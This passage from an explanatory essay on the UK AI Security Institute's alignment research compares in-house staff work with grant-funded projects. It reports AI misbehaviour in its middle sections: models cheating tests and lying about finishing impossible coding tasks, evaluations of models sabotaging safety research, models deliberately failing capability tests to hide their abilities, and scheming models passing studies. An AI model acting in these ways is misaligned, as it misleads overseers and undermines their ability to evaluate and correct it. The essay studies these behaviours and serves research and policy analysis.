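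But AISI hadn't built up most of Irving's expertise. Before joining, Irving had worked on machine learning for ten years and led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. The government then used that experience for about two years while paying Irving a civil service salary. AISI seems to have borrowed this expertise rather than lost its own, and the arrangement was worthwhile if its other staff learned enough while Irving was there.

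Working in government changed what the founders could do next. Holness-Tofts gained experience of running an international research fund, and Irving came to believe that much more alignment research could happen outside AI companies. They also began working with Timaeus while at AISI. Resolution has a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers, so it can use what they learned about choosing outside projects. The government gets a real return on its money if its aim is safer AI, especially as Resolution plans to publish openly by default, but a much smaller one if its aim is for ministers to have their own experts.

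Some of the expertise may return as advice, since the AI Security Institute (AISI) named Irving as an adviser to the new agentic risk team. An adviser in California can warn the team about a bad idea and perhaps recommend people to hire. But Irving has a fast-growing organisation to run, and a few hours of advice can't replace a chief scientist who worked with most of AISI's research teams. AISI would also have to keep Irving out of any decision about funding or model access for Resolution.

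Irving's own argument for joining AISI implies that the loss of a senior person will hurt the institute more than it would hurt a company, whatever the reason for leaving. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that technical work close to policy was even shorter of staff than the rest of AI safety, especially of senior researchers. Irving had asked many people whether to join, and all but one favoured AISI over a company's safety team. Irving still thinks that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits, because the companies already have so many that one more adds less.

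AISI could find it harder to keep its next generation of researchers. Irving recommends AISI to people early in their careers as a place to do technical research under excellent mentors, but Resolution doesn't plan to recruit people who still need much mentoring. Its founders admit that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers and reduce the opportunities for younger ones. AISI could end up training people until they are good enough for Resolution to hire, with fewer senior staff left to train the next group. That could still be a reasonable division of labour for alignment research as a whole, but AISI would keep losing the expertise it had built up.

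Private money makes this more likely. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it won't match AI companies' equity. That puts pressure on grant-funded research first, because a university paying a postdoc £48,500 can't compete. Without Resolution's salary figures, we can't tell whether it also pays more than AISI, which offers up to £145,000. Neither Irving's farewell nor the launch post mentions pay as a reason for leaving. But part of the $52 million depends on successful hiring, so Resolution has a strong incentive to recruit quickly from a small pool. It also expects much more philanthropic money to reach AI safety, through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic goes public.

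AISI can compete for researchers with advantages that money doesn't buy. It has access to several companies' models before release, and to records of the models' reasoning that outsiders rarely see. It can work with the intelligence agencies and speak directly to ministers. These advantages matter a great deal to someone who studies deception in new models, but hardly at all to a complexity theorist. AISI will therefore probably find it hardest to keep in-house experts in the subjects where it relies most on grants.

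If absorptive capacity works roughly as Cohen and Levinthal supposed, just two or three theorists could greatly improve AISI's understanding of the work it has funded. They would need time for their own research, or they would slowly become administrators. AISI would also be wise to give each grant a second sponsor, so that the next resignation doesn't leave a project with nobody in government who understands it.

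## What each route has produced

Several people who left AISI in 2026 had already published the work they did there, and the first papers from the Alignment Project's grants came out the same year. Both routes have so far produced mostly theory and arguments. The staff papers have clearer links to AI companies, while the grants are paying for ideas from economics and physics that AISI's own team would probably not have had. None of the papers below describes a method that a company already uses to train its leading models.

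### Papers by AISI's staff

**Prover-estimator debate.** AISI's main theoretical result is a proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that, in their version of debate, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using about as much computation as the prover. An earlier protocol also avoided obfuscated arguments, but only by making the debaters write everything out. For example, a programmer would have had to document why every piece of the code worked, which removes most of the benefit of a short debate.

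This work was only partly in-house. Of the three original authors, Irving was at AISI, and Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras are at Google DeepMind. The three who later corrected the theorem came from universities. Their correction replaced conditional probabilities with marginal ones in the definition of stability, so stability now depends on how likely each part of an argument is without assuming that other parts are true. The first version came out in June 2025 and the corrected one in July 2026.

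So a company, a government institute and two universities share the credit. The involvement of DeepMind researchers is the best evidence that a developer takes the idea seriously, but it doesn't mean that DeepMind trains its models this way.

**Automating alignment research.** A popular plan is to use today's AI agents to help show that the next generation is safe, then use that generation to check the one after it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could fail through mistakes nobody notices, even if the agents don't deliberately sabotage the research. The four researchers all worked at AISI, and their paper presents an argument without experiments.

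Much of alignment research has no clear test of success. An honesty test shows how a model behaves in the test, but somebody then has to judge what that implies about a far more capable model in use. People are bad at such judgements. Later experiments usually expose these errors in physics, but an error in alignment might come to light only when a dangerous system is released.

AI agents could make this worse. Training rewards them for work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. They also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as putting "scheming" in a test's file name, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current models can also hide failure. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

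The paper's most useful point is that several studies together provide weaker evidence if they might all rely on the same false assumption. Suppose ten studies each find no sign that a model is scheming, and a scheming model would be half as likely as a safe one to pass each study. Someone who starts with a 50% suspicion and treats the studies as independent will end up at about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that lets a scheming model pass as easily as a safe one, the suspicion should fall only to about 9%. (These numbers are invented, but the paper describes the same situation in words.) Debate doesn't solve this yet, because existing versions assume that the answers to the smaller questions are easy to combine.

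Bowkis and colleagues compare people supervising advanced AI researchers to a funding body assessing the results of a grant. The comparison is uncomfortable for AISI because, like those supervisors, a funder reading 60 final reports has to judge research it didn't do and notice when several teams have made the same mistake.

Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that reduced ten measurable kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. It cites Bowkis and colleagues for the caveat that this success may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, but the caveat does not amount to a change of plan. Two of the four AISI authors, Pfau and Irving, later helped found Resolution, which intends to automate much of its own research, so they evidently see these as problems to solve rather than reasons to stop automating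 research.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants in simulations of work at an AI company. Because a model might behave well only when it recognised a simulation, the researchers also asked models to distinguish records of these tests from records of AISI's real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models did little better than guessing.

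This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the simulations were realistic. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of escaping detection, and their scenarios might never give it that confidence. In AISI's July 2026 incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 often decided that real targets were part of a simulation. The investigation of that incident is probably AISI's most practical alignment output, because it gave other testers specific advice on interpreting such behaviour.

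This kind of work is more useful than published papers show, because companies' safety staff can act on the red team's findings without telling anyone else.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

AISI highlighted three projects when it announced its grants in February 2026. The most ambitious was LawZero's Scientist AI, a system meant to predict events without having preferences about them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the argument that such a system would be safe. LawZero announced the paper on 2 July. It describes three steps:

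1. **Sorting the data.** Software turns text into statements and labels nearly all of them as something that someone claimed. The system would learn that a person wrote "I must not be shut down", and try to explain why, instead of learning to say it.
2. **Training the predictor.** The predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given the data. Training never rewards it for what happens in the world as a result of its answers.
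3. **Checking each answer.** Before releasing an answer, separate code asks the predictor how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm. If the risk rises too much, the system gives no answer.

A predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident, if it happened to underestimate harm in just the right places. The central theorem limits the chance of this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

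Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group that scores about equally well on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

If C and R exist and are small, the proof takes only a few lines, so the result depends almost entirely on those two numbers. Nobody can calculate either in practice. Experiments could show that R is too big, but Bengio and colleagues say that experiments alone could never certify that it is small enough.

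Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R might be tiny with a chatbot for people in distress. To do severe harm to 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of all of them happening would be 1 in 10 to the power 20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

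The illustration still understates the risk, for the reason Bowkis and colleagues gave about evidence. One false belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once, and the chance might then be nearer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues allow for errors with a common cause. They expect such errors to be rare because nothing in the training pushes towards them, but they assume this rather than prove it.

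AISI had said that the project included a system for tracking where web data came from and how far to trust it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) specifies what such a system must do but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. According to the paper, the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. The paper's argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes or larger AI agents built around the predictor.

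The acknowledgements list ten organisations, including CIFAR and ARIA, but not AISI or the Alignment Project. CIFAR and ARIA belong to the Alignment Project's coalition, so the grant may have come through one of them, but they could equally have supported the work in some other way.

This research is unlikely to have depended on the grant. LawZero already had donations from the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and others while it was being set up. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article from November 2026, puts LawZero's philanthropic backing at launch at $40 million. The Alignment Project's normal maximum of £1 million would be less than 5% of that, whether the figure is in American or Canadian dollars.

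### Economists on hidden abilities

The second project has the clearest connection to its grant. Bergemann, Koh and Morris thank the Alignment Project on the first page of *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) and give the grant number. The paper, which they call preliminary, is dated 2 September, less than seven months after the announcement.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules to give people with private information a reason to behave well. In an auction, for example, the seller doesn't know what each bidder would pay, but good rules can reveal it. Bergemann and colleagues apply this approach to an AI system whose preferences and capabilities are unknown. They start from the fact that a system can hide its capabilities by failing a test on purpose but can't fake capabilities it lacks.

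In the examples, the right action is a number, θ, that depends on the circumstances. If the AI chooses a, the person relying on it loses (a − θ)², so a big mistake is much worse than a small one. An AI with bias b prefers θ + b. If its bias were 2 and it were free to choose any action, the person would lose 4. The person can test the AI first and then decide which actions to permit.

Whether testing helps depends on how ability and bias go together:

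- **More capable systems are less biased.** The person can safely give more freedom to a system that does well on the test. A capable system then has no reason to hide its ability, and a weak one can't fake it. The person does as well as if they had known everything from the start.
- **More capable systems are more biased.** The person would want to restrict any system that did well, so a capable system does badly on purpose. The test is useless, and the best the person can do is to permit the same actions for every system.

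This contributes to a practical question. AI companies commonly decide how widely to release an AI system, and with what safeguards, based partly on what it can do in tests. The model shows that this policy may work very well or not at all, depending on a fact about AI systems that nobody has established.

Another result concerns a weak, trusted AI that supervises a stronger one. If the supervisor can choose from a well-designed set of rewards for the stronger AI, the person can get the ideal outcome without knowing the supervisor's bias. But the supervisor must be able to see the stronger AI's bias, for instance by reading its reasoning, and assuming it can do so comes close to assuming away the hardest part of the problem. Bergemann and colleagues say that their examples are oversimplified and that they hope more serious empirical work will follow.

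AISI had announced work on how an AI adapts to its users over time and on designing what it remembers and forgets, but neither is among the paper's five examples. The team seems to have built a general framework first, which is a sensible order that a rigid milestone might have prevented.

Other researchers soon cited the paper. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), also from September, studies debaters who follow the rules and tell the truth but still reveal things through the transcript that they shouldn't. It discusses both prover-estimator debate and Bergemann and colleagues' paper as related work. Such citations show that researchers are reading work from both routes, but not that anyone has built on it.

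### Physicists on predictable training

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project is about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. A common kind works like a ball rolling into a valley with friction. The ball slows and stops, but it is hard to predict where. Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein helped develop, removes the friction and makes the ball heavier as it gets lower. The ball then moves slowly near the bottom, so it spends most of its time there. A known formula gives the chance of finding it in any particular place. If that held for large models, developers might be able to steer training away from solutions that only look aligned.

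The method used to work badly on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, found a likely reason. Parts of a transformer can rotate without changing its output, and with no friction to stop it, this rotation uses up energy that should go into improving the model. They added random, untrained values that made one direction different from the others. In tests on a model with 124 million parameters, the modified version performed about as well as SOAP, a more complex optimiser that needs more memory.

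This paper can't count as a result of the grant. It is dated 2 February 2026, 18 days before the announcement, and lists Simons funding. Ganguli is named in the acknowledgements, not as an author. The pair do not seem to have published a joint paper since.

The announcement said that the AISI-funded project would test the optimiser "at meaningful scale", including this change to the transformer. Silverstein had already shown that the idea worked on a very small model, so the grant pays for the next step in an existing line of research. That lowers the risk for AISI, but it also makes it more likely that someone else would have funded the work.

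### Other grants, and two from Canada

At least three more papers credit the Alignment Project. One is *How to Avoid Debate*, the theoretical paper that drops the second debater. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) presents another protocol for supervising AI, with working code, and also acknowledges the US National Science Foundation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which Coefficient Giving co-funded, studies attempts to instil good behaviour between a model's main training and its final tuning.

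Canada's first Catalyst grants were for one year from June 2025, so they have had more time to produce results. One went to Bengio's project on the hidden reasons behind a model's output. The LawZero paper includes a very similar idea, an "Explainer" that suggests possible reasons for the predictor to assess. CIFAR is listed in the paper's acknowledgements, but it also supports Bengio through one of its AI chairs, so the listing doesn't show whether the C$100,000 grant paid for any of this work.

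Matthew Taylor and Brian McQuinn received another Catalyst grant for CIPHER, a tool that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign disinformation. They planned to offer it to civil society groups around the world. In January 2026, Davidson said it was still in development. CIPHER isn't alignment research, but unlike most of the alignment projects, it has an obvious way to find out if it works.

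| Grant | Output since February 2026 | Does it credit the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero (Alignment Project) | Safety argument for Scientist AI | No, though it names CIFAR and ARIA |
| Bergemann and Morris (Alignment Project) | Preliminary paper on mechanism design | Yes, by number |
| Silverstein and Ganguli (Alignment Project) | No joint paper apparent | – |
| Bengio (Catalyst) | Possibly part of the LawZero paper | It names CIFAR but no particular grant |
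| Taylor and McQuinn (Catalyst) | No results apparent | – |

### Why the papers don't settle the comparison

AISI's staff had a head start. The first version of the prover-estimator paper came out 14 months after Irving joined the institute. The Alignment Project had announced its awards less than ten months before December 2026, and some teams had to hire people first. Judged on timing alone, a few early papers from 60 projects is neither a good nor a bad result.

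The projects also aim at different things. A test of whether current models sabotage research can be finished in months and then goes out of date. A new theory of incentives for AI may be useless, or may still matter in ten years. There is no common unit for comparing the two. Counting papers is a poor substitute, and it is getting worse because AI now does so much of the work that the count will increasingly reflect how much AI each team uses. The rewinding team used AI to write much of its code and draft parts of the text, and the midtraining team also used it for ideas and experiments.

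AISI chose the three showcased projects, presumably because they sounded impressive, and the staff papers cited here are among the more prominent ones, so neither set is a random sample.

The hardest question is what would have happened without the money. LawZero would almost certainly have written its paper. Bergemann and Morris might never have worked on AI alignment without their grant, in which case it made more difference than LawZero's, whatever the merits of the two papers. The same question applies to staff, since Irving would probably have worked on debate elsewhere, perhaps with the same co-authors.

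### Evidence from American health research

Medical research has better evidence on this last question, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has scored grant applications for decades. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared applicants whose scores fell just above and just below the line for funding. The two groups should be almost equally good, so any later difference is probably due to the money. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. The most likely explanation is that many of the rejected applicants found other funding.

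The figure would be too pessimistic for the Alignment Project. A complexity theorist who doesn't get a grant will keep publishing, but about something else, and a count of papers misses that difference. AISI needs to know whether its money changed what people worked on, as Myers found the NIH's targeted grants did. Only AISI has the data to find out. It could follow both the 60 teams it funded and the 41 shortlisted teams it turned down, though with only 101 teams the answer would be rough.

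Another well-known study compares the terms offered by two funders. In the period it covers, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, supported leading American biologists for five years at a time. It chose people rather than projects, let them change direction, and was fairly forgiving at the first review. An ordinary NIH grant usually lasted three to five years, paid for a project the scientist had described in advance, and was hard to renew without results.

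*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but relied on NIH grants. It gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees, and tracked how each scientist's output changed over time. Appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, and the number in the top 1% for citations by 96%. The appointees also moved into newer subjects and had more flops, as one would expect of people taking bigger risks.

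The study can't fully separate the effect of the terms from the effect of the generous funding and prestige the charity also provided. The charity's selectors may also have spotted promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. But the effect on the very best papers is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

The Howard Hughes example doesn't favour either route, because the charity formally employs its scientists but lets them stay in their university laboratories and choose their own questions. They have the security of a job and the freedom of a grant. AISI has offered that combination to neither its staff nor the teams it paid directly. Its staff have jobs, but managers can redirect them, and the teams were advised to plan for four to six months. If the lesson carries over to alignment, AISI should give good researchers several years to pursue their own questions, wherever they work.

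This result may not carry over to alignment. The biologists were established scientists in a mature field, where their peers could recognise an important result within a few years. Alignment has fewer people with a long record to judge, and less agreement about what counts as progress. Biologists could also tolerate the failed projects. A government that expects dangerous AI systems within five years may not want to wait that long for a first review, though it has no better evidence that short grants would produce useful results sooner.

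The closest parallel to AISI's choice is inside the NIH, which spends roughly a tenth of its budget on its own laboratories and most of the rest on outside teams. There doesn't seem to be an equally careful comparison of the two, and one would be difficult to do well. The NIH's own scientists have a large research hospital on their main campus, and reviewers judge them mainly on their recent work rather than on proposals for future work. If they produced more than outside teams for the same money, it might be because of the hospital or the style of review, and AISI could copy only the style of review.
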